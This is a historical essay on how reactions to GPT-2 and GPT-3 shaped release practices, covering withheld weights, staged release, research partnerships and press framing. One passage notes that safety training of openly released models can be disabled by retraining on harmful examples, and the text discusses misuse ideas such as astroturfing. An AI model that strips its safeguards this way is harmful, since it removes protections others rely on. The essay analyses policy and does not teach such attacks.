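# How early public reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3 shaped the AI safety agenda

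## Language models and the sharing of AI research before 2019

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, computer systems that write text by predicting which word comes next. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. It initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and journalists, bloggers and AI researchers argued over that decision for much of the year. They argued again when OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model itself. Several practices that AI laboratories now count as safety work took shape around the same time. It is hard to establish whether the arguments produced them, partly because some of the ideas were published before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

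### What a language model is

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might follow a given stretch of text. After "she poured the tea into the", the word "cup" should get a high probability and "carburettor" a very low one. A program produces writing by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text for as long as the user wants.

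To train the model, the developer runs it over a huge quantity of human writing, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the actual word would have scored slightly higher. Those numbers are the model's parameters, and their values at the end of training are its weights. Toby Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that learning grammar improves a model's predictions only up to a point. To keep improving, the model has to learn something about how the world works.

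GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it chose by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The model could write stories and news articles that stayed coherent for a page or more. It could also translate and summarise text to a limited degree, though OpenAI had not trained it for either task. Its output was erratic. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

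GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times the size. It had 175 billion parameters (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, according to a workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). After a user showed it a few worked examples of a new task, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. Human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from ones people had written.

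### Why holding the weights matters more than reading the paper

A research paper explains how to build a model. The built model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. At four bytes per number, GPT-2's weights would fill about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Anyone with the weights and a short program defining the model's structure can run the model.

Training GPT-3 cost far more than running it. Brown and colleagues report that training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, against tens for GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) An outside estimate that Shevlane cites puts the bill for training GPT-3 at around $5 million. Generating a hundred pages of output with the trained model used roughly 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity. Someone who has the weights can therefore do without the money, machines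 and engineers that someone with only the paper would need to train the model.

In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have shown that bad actors can disable such safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples. The developer also cannot take a published model back. Shevlane contrasts this with Amazon, which was once able to delete copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles because it had kept control of the software on the device. A laboratory has no such control over the computers of people who download its model. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of published weights as international and irreversible.

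Some researchers who feared a rush towards more powerful AI thought the GPT-3 paper did more harm than the model's weights could, because it showed every well-funded laboratory that models improved simply by being made bigger. The AI researcher Connor Leahy told Shevlane that publishing this and related papers was "one of the most dangerous things anyone has ever done". The weights matter most to people worried about misuse of a particular model, since spammers and propagandists are unlikely to train their own, but a paper alone can speed up the whole field. OpenAI publicly justified its caution over GPT-2 by the risk of misuse, so the 2019 debate was mostly about weights.

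### The custom of publishing everything

AI researchers had firm expectations about sharing their work well before GPT-2. In Shevlane's account, these centred on the conference paper, which is usually about eight pages long. Other researchers review it on scientific merit for one of a few large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Once it is published, the ideas in it belong to everybody. Authors can ask for a citation, but unless they hold a patent they cannot stop anyone from using the method or control how it is used. Hiring and promotion depend heavily on these papers, in company laboratories as well as universities.

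AI researchers published code alongside their papers, posting it on GitHub, a site for sharing programs. Reviewers looked favourably on this. If running the code would take weeks and thousands of dollars, colleagues generally expected the trained model as well. They also expected any new dataset, although Google and Facebook kept some of theirs in-house. Sharing mattered scientifically because a paper about a model reports an experiment, and a sceptical reader needs the code, and often the model, to check the reported performance. It also let the next group start from the finished model instead of rebuilding it.

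The field was strengthening its custom of open research just as OpenAI departed from it. In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading conference, introduced a reproducibility programme with a policy on submitting code, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020) explain the programme with the familiar arguments that repeating a result is a necessary step in verifying it and that open work lets others build on new findings quickly. By this standard, a laboratory that reported striking results but withheld the model was asking others to take those results on trust.

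Shevlane criticises this system because nobody in it had the job of asking whether a model might do harm. In Shevlane's view, models leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because other researchers treat them as scientific findings, even though they are also working tools. Openness even helps researchers avoid responsibility, since they need never learn what others do with a model they have given away. The researchers Shevlane interviewed usually defended openness by citing its benefits within science, and often seemed to regard wider access as a welcome extra. That defence is reasonable for a paper about a minor improvement in accuracy, but weaker when an outsider can put the model straight to use.

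### Two documents from 2018

Concern about the misuse of AI was already growing. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found is in a 2016 Quora answer by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow. Goodfellow thought that harm done by people using AI deserved more attention than machines with goals of their own.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published that February, turned that worry into a research programme. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, and its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and about a dozen other institutions. They looked about five years ahead and considered attacks on computer systems, on people and property, and on political life. Their examples included the use of synthetic images, audio and text to impersonate people or sway opinion. Their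 four main recommendations were fairly mild: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and a wider range of people should join the discussion.

The part that bears most on GPT-2 is a list of open questions about publishing. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons, as computer security specialists do when they give a company time to fix a flaw. They suggested three arrangements worth studying:

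- an assessment of risk before publication, in areas of special concern
- "central access" services, where customers use a capability without getting its technical details
- selective sharing with organisations that meet standards of security and ethics

All of these appeared at OpenAI in some form within about two years. The paper also stressed the benefits of openness and warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. It noted that when AI researchers did withhold results, the usual reason was intellectual property. Withholding research was therefore not new in 2019, but it was new for a laboratory to give public safety as the reason. Shevlane knows of no earlier attempt in AI to reorganise the sharing of research around risk.

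The other document is OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from the spring of 2018. Clark (2018) called it "recently published" in written testimony to a US House committee dated 18 April. Most of the Charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In one sentence near the end, OpenAI noted that it published most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent laboratory was arguing this in public.

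Some of the same people worked on these documents and on GPT-2. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, co-wrote the malicious-use report, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined them there. All three are named on the GPT-2 announcement. One of the report's authors, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap", and that acting on them was harder. Public reaction to GPT-2 therefore cannot have given OpenAI the idea of restricting a model. At most it could have affected how the company did so, how long it persisted, and whether anyone else followed.

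### Telling influence from coincidence

The best evidence that a reaction mattered is a decision-maker's statement that it changed a decision, but even such statements need careful reading. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, lists what gave the company confidence to publish the larger versions: minimal evidence of misuse, the model's benefits, and lessons from partners and from discussions about responsible publication. OpenAI was in a position to know its own reasons, but a company also has reasons to present itself as responsive to others, and the list does not show which factors were decisive.

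The next kind of evidence is a documented change soon after a specific criticism. If critics complain that outsiders cannot examine a model, and the laboratory opens a scheme for outside researchers within weeks, that is some evidence that the criticism prompted the change. The evidence is weaker if the laboratory had already planned the scheme.

Brundage and colleagues had described central access services a year before the dispute over GPT-2 began. That OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 after the dispute is therefore only weak evidence that it did so in response.

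Much of the testimony about these years comes from 42 interviews that Shevlane conducted with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour. Shevlane also collected thousands of tweets. The interviewees worked in universities and company laboratories and mostly appear under pseudonyms. They were not a random sample, since Shevlane met some at conferences and found others through bulk emails that most recipients ignored. Those who replied were probably more interested than their colleagues in risk and publication. The study did not cover policymakers, and Shevlane did not have free access to OpenAI's internal deliberations. Shevlane also discloses having joined the AI company DeepMind in April 2022, after drafting the thesis but before finishing the revisions. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers reasoned, but much weaker evidence of what influenced governments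 or funders.

People may have responded to the models themselves, with media coverage making little difference. This is the main alternative to explanations based on public reaction, and it seems right for OpenAI's first decision. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron recalled that colleagues tried out GPT-2 inside the company during 2018, and that people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, then posted samples that alarmed colleagues further. The public had not yet heard of GPT-2. Cameron was speaking in 2020, after the row was over, and may have remembered events as neater than they were. Cameron also said of the expected reception that "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out", so staff may have considered the public reaction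 before it happened, which would be hard to detect unless someone admitted it.

For later decisions, the effect of the models themselves can in principle be distinguished from the effect of the public reaction. If the models caused the changes, people who had tried them should have changed course whether or not the press took notice, whereas changes caused by the reaction should resemble what critics had asked for. In practice the causes overlap. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 covered a far wider range of risks than its discussion of GPT-2 had. Shevlane attributes this to selling access, which gave the company finer control and so more reason to think in detail, but concedes that GPT-3 was also more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think. A year of public criticism over GPT-2 may also have contributed.

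## The GPT-2 announcement of February 2019 and the reaction to it

The fake news that Cameron generated over the winter was one reason for OpenAI to hold GPT-2 back, and a blog post by a Google team was another. The post, published on 29 January 2019, described Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the design's exciting uses. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI's staff read this and concluded that Google was working on the same thing and would handle its release in the usual way. They thought OpenAI "should try and frame this" first.

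Cameron also described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing". Progress was fast, and unless laboratories started changing their publication habits while the idea still looked like a joke, they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter. OpenAI could have withheld the model without telling anyone, but it needed people to notice the decision if it was to influence other laboratories.

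### What OpenAI told journalists and the public

OpenAI first emailed selected journalists under embargo, a routine corporate practice in which reporters agree to publish nothing before a set time. According to the technology news site The Next Web, about half of the email was about GPT-2 and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Some reporters could also try the full model. Staff at the Guardian gave it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and it continued with a narrator who drives to a new job in Seattle and is then teaching in rural China in 2045. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* reproduced the exchange. The Guardian also printed a fake news article that the model had written in 15 seconds.

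OpenAI published its own post on 14 February. It opened with the model's abilities and some samples, the most famous of which starts from a two-sentence prompt about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's nine-paragraph continuation includes quotes from a fictional Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. This version reportedly took ten attempts.

OpenAI was fairly open about such selection. It explained in a footnote to the post that staff had picked the samples by hand but thought them not too unrepresentative, and it wrote in the main text that a good sample usually took a few tries. The model succeeded about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects, and it also repeated itself and changed topic abruptly. Anyone hoping to use it for propaganda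 would therefore have needed a person to sift the output, at least for long pieces.

After the samples came the possible uses. OpenAI expected writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It also listed four ways in which people might misuse such models:

- producing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
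- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money)

The post contains no estimate of how likely any of these was, or how much easier GPT-2 would make it. The closest thing to a demonstration is a remark that OpenAI could train the model further on Amazon reviews and then have it write new ones with a chosen star rating and product type.

OpenAI released a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, less than a tenth of the full size, together with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Shevlane notes that the small model came with a standard open-source licence plus one line asking people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label what they wrote with it. Shevlane knows of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce this.

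The post's explanation was much more tentative than most of the coverage suggested. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model. Withholding the weights would only limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. OpenAI also asked governments to track the abilities and spread of AI systems more systematically. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but did not promise to release anything then.

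### How "not sure" became "too dangerous"

OpenAI wrote in the post that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". This was a reason for caution rather than a finding about GPT-2, and the phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the post.

Headline writers almost immediately presented GPT-2 as dangerous. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, picked out two early examples in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced. They were Tom Simonite's Wired article, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and Hannah Jane Parkinson's Guardian piece, "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", a headline presumably written half in jest.

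By the next day journalists were attributing the judgement to OpenAI itself. The opening sentence of Cockburn's (2019) Independent article, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, described the software as "too dangerous to make public, its creators say". The first five words match Wired's. That may be a coincidence, but it fits Lipton's account that most news sites paraphrased the articles that had broken the story. Gizmodo's headline also attributed to OpenAI the claim that its text generator was "Too Dangerous to Release". TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, recorded by Bailey in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, did not say whose judgement it was and ended "It's Considered too Dangerous to Release".

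The gap is easiest to see in The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*. The article quotes a remark that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had made to another publication: "if this technology matures, it could be used for disinformation or propaganda". Clark was talking about what text generators might become, but the headline described a program that already existed.

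An accurate headline was perfectly possible. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) came out on the day of the announcement and is alarming enough, but it concerns a risk. The articles under the worse headlines were often better too. Cockburn quoted OpenAI's sentence about reasonable samples half the time, and Gizmodo reported both that figure and the promise to say more in six months. (Gizmodo also wrote that OpenAI had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", which it had not. It had restricted who could have the results.)

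The Next Web put much of the blame on OpenAI for sending journalists a single email about two different subjects. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant to suggest that they knew this model was dangerous. They were not certain it was safe, and they worried more about text generators as a class. Someone who reads that a laboratory is withholding a program for fear of misuse will naturally conclude that the laboratory thinks it too dangerous to release, at least for now. That is a fairly accurate summary of what OpenAI did, but it omits OpenAI's doubt, which appeared well down the post, after the sample story about unicorns and the benchmark scores.

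The Next Web also wrote that the public probably still believed the headlines, and that such coverage distorts politicians' views. Both claims are plausible, but it offered no evidence for either. The phrase itself did last, and it came back in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Complaints about the announcement

Much of the anger among researchers was about how OpenAI publicized GPT-2, which was a separate issue from whether it was right to withhold the model. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using danger as clickbait. François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, called the release an irresponsible publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported.

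Lipton was more divided. He thought OpenAI's staff, who often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, might well have been alarmed by the fake articles. But he also thought OpenAI had a record of promoting immature work on its blog by playing up the safety angle. It had once got into the New York Times with the unsurprising result that a learning system with the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour. The stories about GPT-2 had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's post, so Lipton suspected a planned rollout.

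OpenAI deliberately led its publicity for GPT-2 with the model's possible harms, as Jack Clark explained in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast recorded on the day of the release. He compared OpenAI to the maker of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass, and said most manufacturers would not "lead their press strategy" with the leak. OpenAI did so because it thought journalists considered the harms of AI undercovered and would produce a better discussion if someone gave them the subject. His colleague Amanda Askell gave a simpler reason, honesty. If OpenAI was going to withhold a model, she said, it should tell people and explain why, so that those who disagreed could at least follow its reasoning.

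The critics were right that OpenAI sought attention, but there is less evidence that it invented or inflated a danger to get it. Shevlane's interviewees said people inside the company were worried months before any journalist heard of GPT-2. The interviewees had an interest in remembering it that way, but Clark was also candid about press strategy, which would be odd if the announcement were a stunt.

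Shevlane suggests that OpenAI would have met some suspicion however it had worded the announcement. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to argue that the model can do something new and powerful, which in a scientific field is also a claim to credit. University researchers already resented company laboratories for marketing their papers better and collecting more than their share of citations, and many of them saw the warning about GPT-2 as OpenAI crediting itself with a breakthrough.

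Some researchers also objected that GPT-2 was not news. Lipton blamed what he called a demand-driven news cycle, in which a large audience will click on anything about AI, reporters have to produce more stories than they can investigate, and the blogs of famous laboratories supply them with material. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, disagreed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He accepted that the model contained no new algorithm but thought that academics were judging it by the wrong standard. Every layperson he had talked to was amazed by it. A commenter on Lipton's blog, who ran a health communication centre at Northwestern University and had followed machine learning since the 1980s, likewise said that people outside the field had no idea programs could now write connected prose. Lipton agreed that the public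 ought to know, but thought a splashy press release with a half-formed policy agenda was a poor way to tell them.

On 19 February Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, raised a more practical complaint, tweeting that OpenAI had shown the large model to journalists but, as far as Gardner knew, not to researchers. This seems to have been true, and it was a mistake. OpenAI had shown drafts of its post to several outsiders, including the law professor Ryan Calo, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and Sam Bowman, who studies language models at New York University, but reading a draft did not let them test the model. Reporters could type in their own prompts, while the people best able to judge the results had to rely on hand-picked samples. OpenAI could have fixed this without publishing any weights by inviting a few specialists to try the model under the same embargo.

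The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without analysing them. EFF had contributed to the malicious-use report a year earlier, so it was not hostile to the idea that some research needs care, and it took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld most of the model. But whatever OpenAI's staff had discussed in private, they had published only a short list of general risks. EFF argued that outsiders could not check those risks or look for ways to reduce them, and that it was hard to tell "just how advanced or scary OpenAI's model really is".

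Clark had more or less conceded the difficulty on Twitter the day after the announcement, when he asked how to assess the risk of a system whose abilities only emerge through testing, and who should do it. Those are fair questions, and nobody had good answers in 2019, but they do not explain why OpenAI published so little of its thinking. This was the most damaging complaint about presentation because, without an assessment, outsiders also could not judge whether OpenAI had made the right decision.

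EFF also criticized the post for calling OpenAI's approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, researchers hold back the details of a flaw until the company responsible has fixed it. EFF pointed out that with GPT-2 there was no company to tell and no fix to wait for, because the weakness was people's tendency to believe what they read. Responsible disclosure also requires eventual publication, and OpenAI had given no date for it. EFF argued that waiting might even make things worse, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while everyone else knew little about them.

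Howard thought the comparison had some merit. When a security researcher publishes a flaw without warning, attackers can exploit it in a zero-day attack before anyone is ready. A model released without notice would leave people similarly unprepared, and Howard was not sure that AI researchers should treat this as normal. The two views are compatible, since warning people before publishing makes sense whether or not a patch is possible. But OpenAI's delay, unlike a security researcher's, had no built-in end.

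### Arguments over withholding the model

Lipton's main objection to the decision itself was that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance. In 2018 the research group AllenNLP had released the language model ELMo and Google had released BERT, and both had reshaped the field. GPT-2 continued this line of work with more data and a larger model, and Lipton thought that any of several dozen strong laboratories might have produced the same thing a month or two later. He argued that OpenAI was behaving as though its technology were special, and asked, if it was not, "what is achieved by withholding it?"

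One researcher whom Shevlane quotes made the point by mocking a test score, tweeting, "So it's dangerous now." GPT-2 had lowered the record perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 17.48. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

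Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied with a different test in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He pointed to LAMBADA, a set of passages designed so that a reader must follow the whole passage to guess a missing word. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on it from 99 to 8.6, compared with perhaps 1 or 2 for people. OpenAI's own results show a smaller improvement in accuracy on the same test, with the share of words guessed exactly right rising only from 59 to 63 per cent, while people manage over 95. Zelikman granted that the gain came from data and computing power, not from a new idea. But GPT-2 was noticeably better than earlier models at staying on the subject for a page, and the fear of fake articles depended on that ability.

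Lipton also thought that an ordinary advance could be harmful, and had regarded machine-written fakes as a real risk since training a much simpler model in 2015 to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. The disagreement was about what one laboratory could achieve by withholding one model when others could build their own.

Howard estimated the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so Howard assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Amazon rented out a machine with eight processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten machines would cost around $50,000. Howard doubled this to $100,000 to allow for mistakes. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and a computer to hold them for about $20,000 and wait ten months. The estimate is rough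 because OpenAI had not published its costs, but even if it were off by a factor of two or three, a government that wanted to step up an existing disinformation campaign could easily afford to train GPT-2, while a student could not.

Several critics considered this decisive. Anandkumar said on a panel the following week that OpenAI's policy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups, who could work from the paper. Bowman, despite having commented on a draft of the post, told Axios (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, 2019) that it felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise", slowing research without a real long-term gain in safety. Even Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, agreed that large companies and governments had the most to gain from such a model and could easily pay for their own.

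Supporters of the delay replied that even a short one was worth having, which was all OpenAI had claimed. Howard expected that it would take at least a couple of months for anyone to match the model. He welcomed the delay because he thought people do not take a threat seriously until they see it. Outside researchers had a comparable model by August. Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use the time to write rules on how companies may use text generators. But a few months is very little time for legislation, and OpenAI's post contains no plan for using the time beyond having a discussion.

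EFF was more worried about the example OpenAI was setting. Private laboratories already had reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and the custom of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected laboratory could decide on its own to ignore that custom, others might too, and the field could start to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". EFF cited BERT, which Google had published less than six months earlier and which had led to a great deal of new research. EFF argued that OpenAI should at least give academics the full model.

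In the 80,000 Hours interview, Miles Brundage answered that OpenAI had explained its reasons openly in the hope of establishing a norm. This does not really address EFF's worry that less scrupulous companies would copy OpenAI in withholding models but not explain why. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged another drawback. He told Zelikman it was sad that tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2 now could not, though he believed OpenAI had acted responsibly.

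### The Photoshop argument

Others doubted that the danger was serious. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human being might also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Anandkumar told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, made this argument at length in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

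Zhang divides dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are destructive, and knowing about them does not protect anyone, so society has to restrict access to them. Forged photographs and machine-written text are deceptive. They work on people who do not know such forgeries are possible, but lose most of their power over people who do. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs because few viewers knew photographs could be altered. When Photoshop arrived in 1988, people feared the worst, but thirty years later society was largely fine, even though a schoolchild can use the program. Everyone has heard of Photoshop, so a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear convinces nobody. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible, and an open release would have done that far better than a research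 blog.

Zhang also argued that GPT-2 was not yet good enough to do much damage. In the unicorn story, for example, the animals are named after their distinctive horn but have four horns one sentence later. Zhang also cited a page of unselected samples as evidence, but it was the wrong page. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

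Zelikman answered that the important threat was astroturfing, or faking widespread public support, rather than forged articles. When the US Federal Communications Commission was considering dropping its net neutrality rules, it received large numbers of fake comments in favour, which people could identify because they followed almost the same template. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. A model like GPT-2 could write any number of short, different and believable comments, which would not need to be especially coherent because real ones are not either.

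Knowing about this possibility does not help much. Someone who distrusts a photograph can look for another source, but someone who knows that half the comments on a forum may be fake cannot tell which ones. Zelikman considered the ways people might adapt and disliked them all. Websites could verify everyone's identity (about 0.1 per cent of Twitter users were verified at the time), but this would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would formalise echo chambers. Or they could write at greater length than a machine could manage, which would work only until the machines improved.

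Zelikman's argument is more convincing on this point. Zhang's remedy works on a forgery that has to persuade a reader by itself, while Zelikman describes a fraud that relies on a large number of messages. But this is a stronger case against text generators in general than against releasing the full GPT-2. The full model's main advantage over earlier ones was coherence across long passages, which a two-line comment barely needs. Someone planning to flood a forum could have got much of the benefit from the small version that OpenAI had already published.

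Howard drew another conclusion from the same fear. If a foreign government used such a model to escalate its propaganda, the only practical defence Howard could see was for many other people to have the same tools, so that they could learn to recognise the output and push back. Howard did not fully endorse this argument for release, but offered it because the case against release had already been heard. Releasing the model would bring malicious use forward, but withholding it would leave the public with weaker defences and less understanding. The post of 15 February ends undecided on whether OpenAI should release it: "Frankly, I don't know." By the following week Howard had sided with OpenAI, telling Axios that it "did the right thing here, even if they communicated it sub-optimally".

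There was more room for agreement on the decision than the tone of the debate suggested. Zhang accepted a short delay before releasing a particularly deceptive technology, as long as OpenAI committed to a date. Zelikman thought non-profit institutions should have the full model under contract for defined research, which is close to what EFF was asking for. Zelikman would also have favoured a fixed delay if the law had any prospect of catching up in that time. In the panel discussion, Askell and Brundage said OpenAI had already considered giving access to vetted researchers and companies. In May, OpenAI adopted a version of that idea, along with a plan to publish larger models in stages, though still without fixed dates.

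## The staged release of GPT-2, May to November 2019

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May 2019, in an update to its February post announcing GPT-2. It defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each release so that people could study the model, discuss it and see how others used it. The update also introduced partnership-based sharing, in which selected outside researchers got the larger models before the public did. OpenAI had not announced either arrangement in February.

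### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. It released them from smallest to largest.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in early documents | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four models, part of the training text and a simple detector |
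| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of a report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final version of the report |

The models themselves did not change. OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first, so documents from early 2019 give the lower figures.

In February OpenAI had justified its caution with a short list of possible misuses. In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the second model:

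- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- how much a person still had to do
- how likely other groups were to build and publish something similar, and when
- how people were using the model, including experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the generator of fake Amazon reviews
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
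- advice from experts and others with a stake in the decision

OpenAI did not say how it weighed the factors behind its decision to release the 355-million-parameter model. It thought this model was riskier than the smallest version of GPT-2 but much less risky than the full one, and believed many groups could already train a model comparable to the 355-million one.

By August OpenAI had reported some evidence on whether readers believed the model's articles, whether software could detect them, whether anyone was misusing the smaller models, and whether other laboratories were willing to hold back similar models. In November it reconsidered much the same questions, along with the model's biases and how much better the full version was than the one already public.

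### How much the critics influenced the plan

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI later dated its staged release policy to February, as though it had been the plan from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) instead described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which fits the original post better. OpenAI may have intended to release the other models in turn, but it had not said so publicly.

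A day after the February announcement, Howard described academic language researchers' response as largely negative. Several parts of OpenAI's May update corresponded to specific complaints. Critics had objected that journalists could try the full model while researchers could not, and OpenAI now invited researchers to apply for access. EFF had complained that OpenAI offered almost no analysis of the risks, and OpenAI now explained what it was weighing. It also published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, which partly answered complaints about hand-picked examples.

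OpenAI did not address other complaints. It set no dates for the remaining releases, and academics outside the partnerships still could not use the two largest models.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for the change. Askell and Brundage said in February that it had already considered giving vetted outsiders access. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, recalled in a later interview that a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out" in April by pointing out how little research they had to base good decisions on. EFF had complained of much the same thing. Outsiders may have prompted the colleague's worry, but Cameron did not say so.

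The criticism therefore probably affected how much OpenAI explained and whom it gave access to the models. There is little sign that it gave OpenAI the idea of releasing them in order of size, which was a fairly obvious next step since OpenAI had trained four models and published one.

### The four research partners

OpenAI named its partners in August. Cornell University was studying how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a particular kind of text).

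OpenAI gave partners the model itself, access through a secure interface, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises the terms in an appendix. Partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to report progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The terms tightly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited.

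Each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. It suggested that laboratories might instead vet researchers once and then let them use several models. It also acknowledged that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

Some researchers found the offer too restrictive to be useful. Rowan Zellers, who studied machine-written news at the University of Washington, recalled in an interview that OpenAI had offered his group an online demo of one of the smaller models, but not its weights. The group also could not change how the program chose each word from the model's predictions. Zellers needed that control because a propagandist could use it to make the output harder to detect. His group built its own model instead.

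The partners were also not fully independent of OpenAI, which chose them and approved their projects. Researchers from the Cornell and Middlebury projects co-authored OpenAI's report. These ties do not make their results wrong, and some results were unwelcome, but nobody outside the arrangement could repeat the tests on the full model until November.

### Fake news about North Korea

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They described their first study in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They envisioned a propaganda operation in which a person writes an article's false opening and a model writes the rest.

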